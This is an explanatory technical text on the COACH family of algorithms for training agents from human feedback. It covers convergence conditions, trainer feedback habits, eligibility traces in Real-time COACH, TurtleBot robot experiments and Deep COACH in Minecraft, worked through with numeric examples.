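The change in the parameters is the learning rate α, times the comment, times the gradient of the log probability of the action taken. The agent needs neither a reward function nor an estimate of V.

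Suppose the untrained dog takes the middle door, the trainer's comment is +2.9, and α is 0.1. The preferences change by

0.1 × 2.9 × (−0.80, +0.85, −0.05) = (−0.232, +0.247, −0.015)

and the policy moves from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.725, 0.219, 0.056). The dog's average score rises from 1.10 to 1.44. The right door becomes slightly more likely although its preference fell, because the preference for the left door fell much further.

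Criticising a habit has less effect because the factor 1 − π(a) is small for any action the agent already takes most of the time. If the dog goes left and receives feedback of −1.1, its preference for the left door falls by only 0.1 × 1.1 × 0.20 = 0.022.

MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant in their robot experiment that leaves out this factor and changes only the preference for the chosen action. The same criticism would then lower the dog's preference for the left door by 0.11. When comments are exact advantages, the variant has the same expected update as the original. But a baseline added to the comments no longer cancels out. If a trainer commented with the raw values 0, 4 and 10, the expected changes would be 0, 0.60 and 0.50, which favour the garden over the kennel. The variant learns faster but depends more on where the trainer puts zero.

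### What the guarantee requires

MacGlashan and colleagues state the condition for convergence as

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where E[f] is the average comment the trainer would give to action a in state s, Q is the action's value under the agent's current policy, and v(s) is any quantity that does not depend on the action. If this holds, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

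The condition is weaker than the phrase "comments are advantages" suggests, because it applies only to the average comment. A trainer's random slips therefore slow learning without biasing it. If a trainer misses 30% of the dog's choices, regardless of which door the dog chose, every average comment is multiplied by 0.7. This has the same effect on the expected update as multiplying the learning rate by 0.7.

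A trainer can only estimate the policy by watching, so they may also be badly wrong about how often the agent takes each action. A trainer who thinks the untrained dog chooses all three doors equally often would put its average at 4.67 points and comment −4.67, −0.67 and +5.33, criticising the middle door even though its true advantage is positive. The expected update is still (−0.88, 0.435, 0.445), because the comments are off by the same amount for all three doors. Fixed comments of 0, 4 and 10, which ignore the dog's habits, would satisfy the condition too.

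A trainer can also misjudge what the agent will do afterwards. Suppose the middle door opens onto a corridor with two more doors, worth 12 and 2 points, and the dog picks the worse one 80% of the time. The middle door is then worth 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points to this dog. A trainer who assumes the dog will choose well in the corridor values the middle door at 12 and praises it more than the right door. This error affects only one action, so it does not cancel. People seem to make such assumptions, since they praised a first step as though the rest of a better route would follow.

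Breaking the condition in this way can help. Exact comments steer the dog to the right door for 10 points, so it gets less and less practice in the corridor, where it could have learned to earn 12. A guarantee of a *local* optimum allows that outcome. The optimistic trainer's comments keep the dog going to the corridor, where further comments can teach it to choose the better door.

Convergence also has conditions. Sutton and colleagues' theorem requires bounded rewards, a smooth policy and learning rates that shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. It proves that the gradient tends to zero. This can also happen at a saddle point, where some small changes would still help, so Shah and colleagues write of convergence to "local optima or saddle points". They also note that the original COACH leaves out the discounting of later visits in d(s), so it does not follow the gradient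 of J exactly in tasks with many steps and γ below 1. They correct this with an episodic version. The omission makes no difference in the three doors example, which involves only one decision.

The gradient also becomes very small when the agent has almost stopped trying alternatives. If the dog's policy is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the expected push towards the right door is about 0.01, compared with 0.445 for the untrained dog. Classical theory cannot rule out that learning stalls there.

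For problems with a single decision, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that softmax updates of this kind reach the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward and that the update uses no baseline, so it covers a trainer whose comments average 0, 4 and 10. The updates succeed because of the factor 1 − π(a). Even if the dog took the same door every time, the combined probability of the other doors would shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t attempts. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the dog cannot keep taking one door forever. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that calculate preferences from features of the actions, if the features meet certain conditions.

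Other gradient methods lack this protection. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) analyses two actions worth 1 and 0 under the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to its effect on the action probabilities. With a fixed baseline below zero, the agent has a positive probability of picking the worse action forever. Such a baseline corresponds to a trainer who praises both actions but praises the better one more. Praise for the worse action makes the agent more likely to repeat it and be praised again, and there is no shrinking factor to slow this cycle.

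A result about infinitely many attempts is of limited use in a short training session. If its policy stayed the same, the untrained dog would have a 36% chance of never trying the right door in twenty attempts.

All of this also assumes that the agent draws its actions at random from its policy. Arumugam and colleagues have their agent always take the most probable action, because trainers find a random mixture hard to judge, but they acknowledge that the theory behind their update requires random sampling. An untrained dog that followed this rule would go left until criticism made the middle door its most probable choice, then take the middle door every time and never discover the kennel.

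### What animal trainers already do

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the advantage reproduces three habits that behaviour analysts, who study how consequences change behaviour, teach to animal trainers. The doors show all of them as the dog improves:

| Dog's policy (left, middle, right) | Average score | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.1 | −1.1 | +2.9 | +8.9 |
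| (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 4.4 | −4.4 | −0.4 | +5.6 |
| (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) | 8.6 | −8.6 | −4.6 | +1.4 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 9.84 | −9.84 | −5.84 | +0.16 |

Praise for the right door falls from +8.9 to +0.16 as the dog adopts it. Behaviour analysts call this diminishing returns. MacGlashan and colleagues see two practical benefits in this. The trainer has less and less to do, and nobody has to decide when training ends and normal use begins. If the well-trained dog does go left, the appropriate comment is a severe −9.84.

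Trainers also comment more strongly on larger changes, a habit called differential feedback. The untrained dog gets three times as much praise for the right door as for the middle one. It takes the middle door three times as often as the right one, so the stronger praise makes the expected pushes nearly equal, at 0.445 and 0.435. Varying the strength of comments can show an animal which behaviour matters most and how urgently it should change.

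The middle door shows policy shaping, with the trainer's praise turning to criticism once the dog's average score passes 4. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (Knox and Stone, 2010) gives the definition of shaping from animal learning, which is reinforcing closer and closer approximations of the target behaviour. This way the animal always has a direction in which to improve. A trainer who waited for the untrained dog to find the kennel could praise only one attempt in twenty.

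Fixed comments of 0, 4 and 10 produce the same expected update as these advantages, so the guarantee does not depend on any of the three habits. The habits suit a human trainer, who can stop commenting on whatever already works. A learning rule for such a trainer must not treat a decline in praise as a sign that the action has become worse.

### Comments without a size

Many interfaces let trainers choose only "good" or "bad". Arumugam and colleagues, for example, record a comment as −1, 0 or +1 and describe it as merely a guide to the direction in which to follow the gradient.

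A trainer who judges the untrained dog perfectly but can report only the sign of the advantage gives −1 for the left door and +1 for each of the others. These comments do not satisfy the condition for convergence, because the middle and right doors get the same comment although their true values differ by 6 points.

The average comment is now −0.80 + 0.15 + 0.05 = −0.60, and the expected change for each door is its probability times the difference between its comment and this average:

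- left: 0.80 × (−1 + 0.60) = −0.32
- middle: 0.15 × (+1 + 0.60) = +0.24
- right: 0.05 × (+1 + 0.60) = +0.08

This still improves the policy, since every preference moves in the right direction. But the push towards the garden is three times the push towards the kennel, when the two should be almost equal. The dog gets the same praise for either door, so its preference grows more for the door it already takes more often.

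The bias builds up over time. Suppose the dog's policy follows the expected update in very small steps until its average score reaches 4, when the trainer starts to criticise the middle door. With exact advantages its policy would then be about (0.34, 0.43, 0.23), while with signs alone it would be about (0.10, 0.83, 0.07), a firm habit of going to the garden. The criticism does then move the dog towards the kennel, but signs alone leave it with a stronger habit to break. This shift also depends on the trainer noticing that a dog which nearly always goes to the garden now scores slightly more than the garden is worth.

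If the agent has a separate preference for every action in every state, comments with the correct sign always push each preference the right way. But in most robots, the same parameters affect behaviour in many situations. For example, a dog might have a single parameter for running rather than walking, which it uses in ten rooms that it visits equally often. Running is worth 1 point more than walking in nine of the rooms and 20 points less in the tenth, which has a steep staircase. Running therefore averages 1.1 points less than walking, so the true gradient lowers the parameter. But if the trainer's comments are only +1 or −1, those from the nine rooms outweigh those from the tenth, and the dog learns to run everywhere. Trainers therefore need some way to say "very bad", even if only by pressing the button several times.

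### What silence means

COACH treats silence as a comment of zero. The update multiplies the comment by the gradient, so silence leaves the policy unchanged. This fits the reading of comments as advantages, where zero means that the action was about as good as usual. The agent cannot tell whether a silent trainer is satisfied or has left the room, but keeping the current policy is a reasonable response in either case.

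Silence does affect learning when a trainer uses it for only one kind of action. A trainer who praises good actions and says nothing about bad ones might give the untrained dog comments of 0, +2.9 and +8.9, for an expected update of (−0.70, 0.30, 0.40). The preference for the left door still falls, because praise for any other door lowers it. A trainer who only criticises, with comments of −1.1, 0 and 0, produces an expected update of (−0.18, 0.13, 0.04). The dog learns to avoid the street but not which alternative is better, so it mostly moves to the one it already preferred.

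TAMER also skips the update when the trainer is silent, both in Shah and colleagues' pseudocode for the original version and in the implementation in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024). But in TAMER, unlike silence, very faint praise can lower the predicted score, as the single +1 for the edge path did in the flower bed example. In COACH, faint praise strengthens the action slightly, and this effect shrinks towards zero as the praise does.

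MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They trained TAMER to stay for the ball with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, and then trained it to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects together, it stayed. The team rewarded it once for staying, and it then drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier ones that it pulled the predicted score for staying below the score for driving. The team also ran a grid simulation with a simplified TAMER that adds each comment to the score. A small reward cannot lower an action's score in that version, so the simulation does not test this fault.

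COACH has its own problem with silence when an agent settles into a mediocre habit. If the dog's policy is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), its average score is 4.02 and the advantage of the middle door is −0.02. A trainer who followed the advantage exactly would say almost nothing, and nearly all the useful information would come from the one attempt in a hundred when the dog went right. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) reports a similar effect in simulations that used the average reward so far as the baseline. After a bad start, the agent took one inferior action most of the time, and the baseline settled close to that action's value.

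The people who scolded a virtual dog for its habitual detour gave feedback that departed from the advantage, which helps in this situation. If the trainer gives the middle door −5 instead of −0.02 and leaves the other comments unchanged, the expected push towards the right door grows from 0.06 to 0.11. The left door also gains a little, but the dog's average score improves about one and a half times as fast.

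## Running the training live

The dog at the three doors made one choice and then waited for a comment, but the TurtleBot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to comment on, so a robot acting at that rate takes 6 to 24 more actions before the trainer presses the "good" button.

The basic COACH update would apply each button press to the robot's newest action, which the trainer has not had time to judge. Most actions would also get no comment, because a trainer who presses a button once a second can comment on only one action in 30. A single "good" button also gives every comment the same strength. MacGlashan and colleagues designed Real-time COACH for these conditions.

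An agent that ignores the delay in its trainer's comments can do worse than one with no trainer. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated trainers whose comments arrived up to two steps late, and found that treating these comments as immediate could harm learning. Their agent assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, and it still learned well when the true probabilities were 30%, 60% and 10%. A rough correction may therefore be enough, at least when delays are this short.

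### The algorithm line by line

Real-time COACH needs a starting policy, a learning rate α, a delay d counted in steps, and one or more values of λ. For each λ it keeps an eligibility trace e, which is a decaying record of recent decisions with one number for each policy parameter. All traces start at zero. At every step t, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from its current policy and carries it out.
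2. It adds up any comments that have just arrived to get f, and notes which λ the trainer has chosen.
3. For every λ, it shrinks the trace and adds the gradient for the decision it made d steps ago: e ← λe + ∇log π(s, a), where s and a are the state and action from step t − d.
4. It changes the policy's parameters along the chosen trace: θ ← θ + α × f × e.

With d = 0 and λ = 0, the trace holds only the latest decision, and step 4 is the same update as in the example of the dog and the doors. The agent updates every trace even while the trainer is silent, so it already has a record of the recent past when a comment arrives.

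The delay d keeps a decision out of the trace until the trainer could have reacted to it. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps (0.198 seconds) on the TurtleBot. This is about as fast as people react, so the trace has to cover slower reactions.

For example, a robot turns towards a ball for 30 steps, or about a second, and then drives forward. The trainer likes the turn but presses "good" 12 steps (0.4 seconds) after it ends. With d = 6 and λ = 0, all the credit goes to driving, because the robot was already driving six steps before the press. With λ = 0.95, the trace contains six driving steps with a total weight of 5.3 and 30 turning steps with a total weight of 11.5, so the turn gets about two-thirds of the credit.

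The turn gets more credit only because it lasted longer. The newest decision in a trace always has the largest weight, so if the turn had taken six steps, driving would have received more credit (5.3 against 3.9). TAMER, as MacGlashan and colleagues configured it for the same robot, spreads each comment evenly over the decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. The newest decision in that window gets no extra weight, but decisions older than 0.8 seconds get no credit.

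### How far back a comment reaches

A decision's weight in the trace after n steps is λⁿ. It halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ steps, which is about 14 steps (0.45 seconds) for λ = 0.95 and about 6,900 steps (nearly four minutes) for λ = 0.9999. MacGlashan and colleagues used both values, and the trainer chose between them by the size of the comment. Comments of +1 and −1 used the short trace, and +4 used the long one.

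| Time between decision and comment | Weight with λ = 0.95 | Weight with λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 seconds | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 second | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 2 seconds | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 10 seconds | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 minute | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 minutes | 0.00 | 0.70 |

About 62% of the credit from a +1 goes to decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, the usual range of reaction times. Credit from a +4 is spread almost equally over everything the robot has done in the last minute. Because the published algorithm never resets a trace, that credit also goes to any mistakes the robot made in that time and to decisions it made under policies it no longer follows.

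The long trace also makes the comment much stronger. The weights in the short trace add up to at most 20. After one minute of continuous training, those in the long trace add up to about 1,660, and the +4 multiplies that total by four. Overall, the +4 pushes the policy more than 300 times as hard as a +1, although most of that push is spread over old decisions.

A simulation shows why a learner might need a longer trace. MacGlashan and colleagues trained COACH on a grid with feedback of +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering forbidden squares and nothing otherwise. With λ = 0 it performed poorly, because the +5 never reached the steps that led to the goal. With λ = 0.9 it settled on reasonable behaviour, although it took longer than Q-learning, a standard algorithm designed for delayed rewards. (Trace length also affects what the agent ends up optimising, which matters when a trainer's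 comments are not advantages.)

Trainers can also strengthen a comment by pressing the button several times in quick succession, and the algorithm adds the presses together. Nobody can press twice within one of the TurtleBot's 33-millisecond steps, so the presses arrive in different steps and add up through the trace. If a trainer presses +1 three times, six steps apart, the decision at the front of the trace on the first press gets a total weight of 1 + 0.74 + 0.54 = 2.28. The second and third presses also credit newer decisions. This is harmless while the robot keeps doing the same thing, but if it has switched to another action, part of the extra praise goes to the wrong action.

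### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The TurtleBot could drive forward or backward, rotate in either direction, or do nothing. The team used only the colour image from its Kinect camera. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1 and to pause training.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed the image features by hand to detect a pink ball that the trainer could move and a fixed cylinder with an orange top. For each object's colour, the software measured how much of it appeared in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid over the image, then scaled that amount in three ways, capping each result at 1. A distant ball covers few pixels and reaches the cap only on the most sensitive scale, while a close one can reach it on all three, so the features roughly indicate distance. The software then took the highest value in each 2 × 8 block of cells, moving the block one cell at a time.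 If the blocks stay inside the grid, this gives seven values for each colour and scale, or 42 in total.

The robot's preference for each action was a weighted sum of these features, plus a learned term between −1 and 1 that gave it a basis for choosing when it saw neither object. The policy had about 215 parameters for five actions. Its small size, and features designed for the two objects in the task, help to explain how a few dozen button presses could be enough to train it.

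The team used the same settings for all five behaviours. The trainer could not see the image features and had to judge the robot by its movements.

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near, turn away when it is far | Learned | Learned |
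| Ball following | Drive to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train with COACH, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. The trainer gave stronger comments for larger changes and less praise as the robot improved.

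The trainer taught the last two behaviours in parts. For the alternate behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to drive to the ball and turn away when it got close, then did the same with the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, turning away from one brought the other into view, and the robot went back and forth between them without further training.

For cylinder navigation, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training called luring. They taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a single +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. This could work because the robot could also see the cylinder while it followed the ball, and the long trace recorded it turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping in front of it. The +4 strengthened the link between seeing the cylinder and taking those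 actions, even though the ball had prompted them.

TAMER, using the same image features, learned the three simple behaviours but tended to forget, so the trainer often had to repeat earlier comments after it learned something new. In the alternate task, training with the cylinder damaged part of what TAMER had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course when it should have driven to the ball. Luring failed, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected, because TAMER has no way to reinforce a long history of actions.

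### Why praise can make TAMER drop an action

MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the same fault that made TAMER stop staying by the ball after a single reward. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

Suppose TAMER has learned from many rapid rewards to score staying at 5 when the robot sees the ball, and from gentler training to score driving forward at 3 when the robot sees the cylinder. In a simple linear model, an action's score is the sum of its weights for the objects in view. When both objects appear, staying scores 5 + 0 = 5 and driving forward scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot stays.

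The trainer now gives a single +1. TAMER had predicted 5, so its error is 1 − 5 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.3, it changes the weight for each visible object by 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2. The score for staying drops to 3.8 − 1.2 = 2.6, which is below 3, and the robot drives forward. If the trainer had managed to give a second +1 for staying, the score would have dropped again, to 1.64. The update also wrongly lowers the score for staying when the ball is alone, from 5 to 3.8, although the trainer did not comment on that situation.

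COACH doesn't predict a score that the praise could fall short of. Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as replacing the reward and COACH as guiding the policy gradient, and the unlearning comes from this difference. If COACH's preferences for the same two actions were 5 and 3, the robot would stay 88% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the update MacGlashan and colleagues used on the TurtleBot, a +1 adds 0.1 to the weight for each visible object. This raises the preference for staying to 5.2, and the robot then stays 90% of the time.

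This holds only if the praise is credited to the right action. If the robot drives for a second and then stops, and the comment arrives less than 0.2 seconds after it stops, all the credit goes to driving.

A TAMER score stops rising when it matches the trainer's usual comment, but in the TurtleBot version of COACH, every +1 adds the same amount to a preference, however strong it already is. After 50 rounds of praise for staying, it could take about 50 scoldings to return the preference to its starting point. COACH therefore benefits from trainers who gradually reduce their praise, though people tend to do this only in part.

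### What the comparison leaves open

The TurtleBot study had one trainer, a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative. They do not report how many times they tried each behaviour, how often training failed, or how accurately the robot performed afterwards. The study shows that an expert can train a real robot this way, but not how reliably the method works or whether a newcomer could use it.

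COACH also differed from TAMER in two ways at once, interpreting comments differently and using a trace that could reach back for minutes. The success with luring is mainly evidence for the long trace, because a comment that reaches back only 0.8 seconds cannot reinforce a whole journey, however it is interpreted. Running COACH with only the short trace would have helped to separate the two effects.

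The forgetting is better evidence about how to interpret comments, but the trainer habitually let praise fade, which favoured COACH. A trainer who always gave the same amount of praise for staying would not have caused the unlearning in the constructed case.

Training times are also hard to compare between robots. MacGlashan and colleagues chose TAMER because it was the only method of this kind they knew to have worked on a similar robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), had used it to teach five navigation behaviours to a wheeled robot called Nexi, again with one of the researchers as the trainer. The simplest-sounding behaviour, driving up to an object and stopping, took 27.3 minutes of active training, compared with under two minutes for each TurtleBot behaviour. But Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 seconds each, so it made roughly 650 to 1,100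 decisions in that time, while a TurtleBot makes about 3,600 in two minutes.

Recent research has done little to fill these gaps, because it mostly tests other methods. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how a robot's appearance relates to a bias towards positive feedback. It reviews TAMER in detail and mentions COACH as a similar method. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) discusses COACH as a way to cope with inconsistent feedback, but its own method learns from comparisons between ratings given within five seconds of each other, and was tested in simulated games. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) takes its feedback format from TAMER and COACH but applies the feedback to recorded demonstrations, with no live robot to respond to the trainer. The TurtleBot study therefore remains the main evidence for Real-time COACH on a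 physical robot.

### Choosing the settings

**Delay.** The TurtleBot's delay of 0.2 seconds suits a trainer who reacts quickly to simple movements, but other tasks can need a much longer one. In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues had people rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse, then shifted the ratings back in time by a fixed amount. After trying the tasks themselves, the researchers chose two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, one second is 30 steps. Trainers also differ in how quickly they react. Among the 50 participants, those with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in hide-and-seek, the fastest-moving game.

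The robot's lag adds to the trainer's, because Nexi took time to start moving visibly after each change of action and a comment could be credited to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made the actions long enough for a trainer to see and judge them. They found that nearly all their failed sessions came from mismatches between what the robot was doing or sensing and what the trainer thought was happening. In the most common mismatch, the tracking system lost the object the robot was supposed to react to. No choice of d can correct that, and the team added an alarm that sounded whenever it happened.

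A simple way to set d is to script the robot to change its behaviour suddenly and time the trainer's response. The measured time includes both the robot's lag and the trainer's reaction time. The shortest response time is a sensible value for d, since the trace can cover slower responses, but d should be larger if most responses are much slower.

The delay may also grow during a session. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) suggest that supervisors who take control when a policy goes wrong may intervene later as the policy improves, because they start to trust it to recover. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, the policy learned less from late interventions than from prompt ones. A supervisor who takes over just before a robot hits a tree shows it how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the path. Late comments could cause a similar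 problem, because they would criticise the last moments before the crash instead of the original wrong turn.

**Trace length.** It is easier to choose a half-life in seconds and then calculate λ than to copy λ from another robot:

λ = 0.5^(length of one step / half-life)

For a half-life of 0.45 seconds, λ is 0.95 with 33-millisecond steps but 0.86 with 100-millisecond steps. If Nexi had used λ = 0.95 with 1.5-second steps, each comment would have had a half-life of 20 seconds.

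The exact length of the credit window may not matter much when the same behaviour lasts for a while. Poole and Lee compared windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds in a simulated navigation task and got success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. These differences are small compared with the variation in the results. Their method does not use a decaying trace, so the comparison is only a rough guide for COACH.

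**Comment values.** The values +1 and −1 are enough for routine comments, and trainers can press repeatedly for emphasis. A comment with a long trace is best saved for the end of a sequence in which nearly everything went well. The TurtleBot's controller sensibly had no matching −4, which would have weakened everything the robot had learned to do in the session. Designers can reset the long trace before each new demonstration so that praise does not reinforce earlier mistakes.

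The learning rate has to be tuned separately for each trace. MacGlashan and colleagues give a rate of 0.05 for their grid simulation but none for the robot, so other teams cannot copy the robot's rate. One option is to divide each trace by the sum of its weights. A +4 would then have four times the total effect of a +1, spread over a longer period.

Wrong settings often produce recognisable faults:

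| What the trainer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| After a scolding, the robot gets worse at recovering from its mistake | The delay is too short, so the comment lands on the recovery | Increase d |
| Praise strengthens whatever the robot did just before the good action | The delay or the short trace is too long | Reduce d or λ |
| The robot learns only the last part of a sequence | The trace is too short | Increase λ, or praise the whole sequence with a long trace |
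| Any praise makes the robot repeat all its recent habits | The trace is too long | Reduce λ, or reset the trace more often |
| One press changes the behaviour completely and the next reverses it | The updates are too large | Lower the learning rate |
| The robot keeps up an old habit despite repeated scolding | Earlier praise has made the preference very strong | Scold more strongly now, and let praise fade sooner next time |

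Several of these faults look alike while the policy is still changing. Nexi's remote control had a button that turned learning off while the robot kept acting on what it had already learned. With learning off, a trainer can check whether a fault is a lasting habit or just a reaction to the last comment.

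## Training a neural network and reusing old comments

The TurtleBot's policy had about 215 parameters and used features designed for one ball and one cylinder. In 2019 Arumugam and colleagues trained an agent to act in the video game Minecraft from screen images alone. Each image is 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. Their method, Deep COACH, uses a neural network as the policy and learns from each comment many times.

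A neural network needs many small updates because each parameter affects its response to many pictures, and an update large enough to correct one response can spoil others. Deep reinforcement learning therefore usually takes millions of steps of experience. The trainers in Minecraft gave fewer than 100 comments to teach a task. Real-time COACH changes the policy only when a comment arrives, so it would have made fewer than 100 updates. Deep COACH reduces the number of parameters that must be learned from the comments, and makes hundreds of updates from the same comments.

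### A frozen image encoder

Most of the network learns before the trainer gives any comments. An agent moves around the Minecraft room at random and collects 10,000 pictures. The researchers use these to train an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each picture to 100 numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, so it requires no comments.

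Deep COACH keeps the encoder and freezes it. The encoder has roughly 900,000 parameters and the same layout as a network that DeepMind trained to play Atari games, except that its final layers are smaller. Two layers with at most 30 hidden units turn the encoder's 100 outputs into probabilities of going forward, rotating left and rotating right. The trainer's comments change only these layers, which have at most about 4,000 parameters.

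Because the encoder is frozen, bad comments cannot damage the agent's vision, and the same encoder can serve several tasks in the same surroundings. However, an autoencoder learns to preserve whatever helps rebuild the picture, which may not include everything the task requires. A gold block in a bare room is easy to preserve, but a small warning light covers few pixels and might be lost from the 100 numbers. If it were, no comment could teach the agent to react to it. Where demonstrations of the task are available, Arumugam and colleagues suggest learning the initial policy from those instead.

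### Windows that end in a comment

Deep reinforcement learning often stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. Deep COACH stores windows, which are short runs of decisions that end with one the trainer commented on. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the most probable action and records the probability p that its policy gave that action.
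2. It adds the decision from d steps ago to the current window, with any comment that has just arrived.
3. If there is a comment, it cuts the window to the last L decisions, stores it in the buffer and starts a new window.
4. It draws m windows from the buffer at random. For each one it builds a trace from zero, e ← λe + (π(a|s) / p) × ∇log π(a|s), using its current policy π, and multiplies the finished trace by the window's comment.
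5. It averages the m results, adds a term that favours varied policies, and changes the parameters in that direction.

The fraction π(a|s) / p is an importance ratio. If an action had a probability of 0.2 when the agent took it and has a probability of 0.6 now, the stored decision gets a weight of 3, because the current policy would produce it three times as often.

Arumugam and colleagues chose these settings after what they describe as prolonged but informal tuning:

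| Setting | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Delay d | 1 step | Just over a second |
| Trace decay λ | 0.35 | The last decision gets 65% of the credit and the last two get 88% |
| Window length L | 10 decisions | The oldest decision has less than 0.01% of the weight of the newest |
| Batch size m | 16 windows | Each update averages 16 comments |
| Entropy weight β | 1.5 | A strong push towards equal probabilities |
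| Learning rate α | 0.00025 | The optimiser, RMSProp, rescales each update |

With λ this low, a window of four decisions would have worked almost as well as one of ten. The step length is also worth checking before copying the settings, because a footnote gives four actions per second, which conflicts with a one-step delay of over a second. The 500-step sessions took at least ten minutes, which fits the longer step.

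The agent repeats steps 4 and 5 whether or not the trainer has just commented. A session of 500 steps can therefore include nearly 500 updates and 8,000 draws from the buffer, so the agent uses each of 100 comments about 80 times on average.

Because of this reuse, the agent keeps learning from old comments while the trainer is silent, whereas in COACH silence leaves the policy unchanged. New comments also no longer have priority. Once the buffer holds 100 windows, the newest has only about a 15% chance of being in the next batch of 16.

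### Making the behaviour easy to change

A trainer who sees no effect from a comment may become frustrated and give up. Deep COACH makes changes in behaviour visible by keeping the action probabilities close together. To do this, it adds β∇H to the update, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the policy's entropy. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely, so the added term pushes the probabilities towards an even spread.

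An entropy weight of 1.5 strongly limits how far praise can raise an action's probability. Suppose there is one state with three actions, every sampled comment is +1 for the same action, and all importance ratios are 1. The praise raises that action's probability and the entropy term lowers it, and the two balance at about 60%, however long the praise continues.

A scolding then has a quick effect. If the policy is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the preference for the first action exceeds each of the others by 1.1, and one scolding narrows that gap by 0.6α. If the policy is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the gap is 6.9 and one scolding narrows it by only 0.003α. The first agent will therefore soon try something else, while the second will hardly change its behaviour.

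The entropy term is also why the agent cannot draw its actions at random from its policy. With probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), it would choose a wrong action 40% of the time even after perfect training. The agent instead takes the most probable action, so its behaviour is steady even though the policy is almost undecided.

### Two tasks in Minecraft

Both tasks took place in a 10 × 10 room with a gold block in the middle. In goal navigation, the agent started at a random place and had to reach the block within 200 steps. In perimeter patrol, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Two of the authors were the trainers. Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, and with the original COACH, which used a linear policy on the same 100 encoded numbers.

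| Method | Goal navigation (five trials) | Perimeter patrol (three trials of 500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Circled the room, with brief lapses near the end |
| Deep TAMER | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Circled more slowly, with frequent stops |
| Linear COACH | Sometimes reached the block, but failed from other starting places | Kept a fairly steady distance from the centre, but did not circle regularly |

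Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes. Two experts trained the network from pixels with very few comments, but the room had only one landmark and the agent had only three actions to choose from. Arumugam and colleagues leave the question of how well a newcomer could train it to future work.

Linear COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change that. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that the cause was mapping so many inputs directly to so few actions. The missing entropy term is at least as likely a cause, since negative feedback barely changes the probability of an action when that probability is near 1. Linear COACH also had no replay buffer and used plain gradient descent. Its learning rate was the same as Deep COACH's, but Deep COACH used RMSProp, which rescales gradients, so the updates differed in size. The researchers did not test these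 differences one at a time, so the comparison supports Deep COACH as a whole, not any single part of it.

Deep TAMER needed many comments before its behaviour changed. It spread each comment over the actions taken 0.2 to 2 seconds before it, so comments on a left turn and a right turn overlapped, and the agent sometimes turned back and forth between the two. That fault comes from how it assigned credit and is weak evidence about which reading of the comments is better.

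Both deep methods forgot things they had learned. Towards the end of the patrol task, the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut through the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky updates from the replay buffer. The agent almost always recovered after a few more updates. In some Deep TAMER trials, the forgetting was permanent.

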